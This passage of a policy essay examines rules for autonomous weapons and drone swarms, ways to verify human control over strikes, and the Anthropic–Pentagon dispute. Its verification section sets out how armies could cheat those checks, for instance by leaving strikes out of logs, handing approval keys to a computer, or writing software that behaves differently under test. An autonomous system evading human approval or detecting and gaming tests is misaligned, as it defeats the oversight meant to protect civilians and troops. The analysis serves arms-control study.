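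The earlier order for fifty drones fits the draft well, because the order limited the type of target, the area, the time and the number of warheads. Jamming would not necessarily make the swarm unlawful, since the draft accepts an automatic mechanism for disabling the weapon in place of timely deactivation by a person. But the draft would not allow the drones to significantly change their own mission parameters, for example by extending the area when they found no radars.

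The draft would also prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. This could rule out a swarm that coordinates in ways its commander cannot foresee. It could also rule out the ten drones near Bakhmut if, as reported, they were set to destroy anything in the area.

One measure calls for a human to assess legal obligations, including the effects of selecting and engaging targets, but does not specify whether this must happen before launch or before each strike. Türkiye endorsed the looser reading just before the September report was adopted. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, its delegate said that references to control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control throughout a weapon's use, and that autonomous functions would remain acceptable within limits a person had already authorised.

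The ICRC (2026) wants a stricter text that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature. Those rules would still allow the fifty drones to attack radars, but would prohibit using a swarm to target infantry.

### Checking a software setting

Suppose an inspector visits a warehouse with 500 attack drones, all programmed to require an operator's approval before they attack. The inspector can count the drones, measure the warheads and even read the code. But an engineer could remove the approval requirement in a minute, and an update could reach every drone that night without any change visible to satellites.

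The expert group's chair explained in September that the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. A drone that can attack without approval would therefore count even when the setting that allows this is off. This makes it easier to decide which weapons the rules cover, but inspectors would still need to know how an army used them.

Nobody can easily check the Lima promise either. It is credible mainly because breaking it would endanger the country that did so. Breaking a promise about swarms would not carry the same danger, so that promise would need better checks.

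The December draft provides for no checks by outsiders. It encourages states to exchange their review practices voluntarily and expects them to investigate their own incidents. Türkiye insisted that the September report not require anyone to share source code or training data, which is what an inspector would most want to see.

### Possible checks and how to cheat them

Armies could log what each drone detected, who approved the strike and when. To make later forgery harder, a government could publish a daily digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that would no longer match the logs if anyone altered an entry. It could then keep the logs secret during the war and open them afterwards. Single-use drones destroy their own records on impact, so they would have to transmit them first, and jamming could prevent that.

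The simplest way to cheat is to leave unapproved strikes out of the log. Inspectors could make this harder by comparing the log with the number of warheads used. If an army fired 1,000 warheads and logged 940 strikes, it would have to explain the other 60 warheads. If the log was complete, inspectors could check a random sample instead of every entry. If 5 per cent of strikes lacked approval, a sample of 60 entries would include at least one such strike about 95 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent did, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent.

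A log can also record an approval that someone gave without properly considering the target. Timestamps help a little in detecting this, because they can show that someone approved 300 targets in ten minutes, an average of two seconds each.

Authentication hardware could keep a drone's warhead locked until it received a signed approval. Inspectors could pick drones at random and test whether the lock worked. Even a perfect lock would show only that somebody's key had signed the order, and an army could give the key to a computer that approved everything. Requiring an officer's fingerprint and a separate key press for each strike would make approval harder to automate. An army could still keep a second stock of drones without locks, and it would have a strong reason to do so if it expected jamming to block approvals.

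Limits on swarm size would be hard to verify because which drones belong to a swarm depends on software. A country limited to swarms of 100 could launch ten at once and let them share data. Observers might count 1,000 drones without knowing whether they were coordinating. It would be more reliable to limit physical things, such as the number of launch vehicles, the number of tubes on each, or the total stock of armed drones. Inspectors could count launch vehicles much as they once counted missiles. But small quadcopters don't need special launch vehicles, and armies can arm commercial quadcopters.

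Kallenborn proposed narrower limits in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* (2021). One model is the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The other is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sorts chemicals into groups with different restrictions. Under the second model, defensive guns at sea would be in a low-risk group, and weapons that use machine learning to attack people would be in a higher-risk one.

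This might win over governments that want to keep their ship defences, but the landmine comparison is less helpful for inspectors. They can test how much weight sets off a mine. Whether a drone targets tanks or people depends largely on its recognition software, which an army can replace. The warhead gives some indication of the intended target, since a charge built to pierce armour differs from one that scatters fragments, but some warheads do both.

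Shared testing would let foreign observers watch how a swarm behaves when it loses its link or meets a surrendering soldier. The host could cheat by testing a special version or by writing software that detects the test. Volkswagen used such software to make its diesel cars run more cleanly in the laboratory than on the road. To guard against this, observers could choose the drones and scenarios on the day, then record a fingerprint of the software to compare with any recovered from wreckage in later fighting. The computer recovered in Zaporizhzhia suggests that such comparisons are sometimes possible, but frequent updates would make a mismatch hard to interpret.

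Tests are also weak evidence about rare mistakes. After 300 trials without an error, observers could be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate was below about 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 10,000, they would need roughly 30,000 error-free trials. Few armies would let rivals watch that many, since each trial might teach the rivals how to fool the drones.

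Together, these checks could expose a large, sustained breach, particularly after a war, but they would be much less likely to catch an army that changed the setting for one night.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI to armies can also set limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use, and its officials argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. They also said they did not intend to use AI in weapons without human involvement.

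Amodei replied in a statement in late February that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger troops and civilians. But he thought such weapons might prove essential to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

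The Pentagon's objection to a company's veto is reasonable in a democracy, where voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. But it does not address reliability, and a supplier that knows its product's faults has good reason to refuse a dangerous use. If officials had no plans for such weapons, they would have given up little in the short term by accepting the limit, but they would have set a precedent for other suppliers to demand their own conditions.

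A supplier's refusal also has limited effect while the customer can go elsewhere. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within days. Many attack drones need only small recognition programs, which an army can train itself. A supplier can sometimes detect misuse, as Anthropic did with the Russian freelancers, but only while customers use its models through its service. Once the software is inside a drone, the supplier may know little more about its settings than a foreign inspector would.
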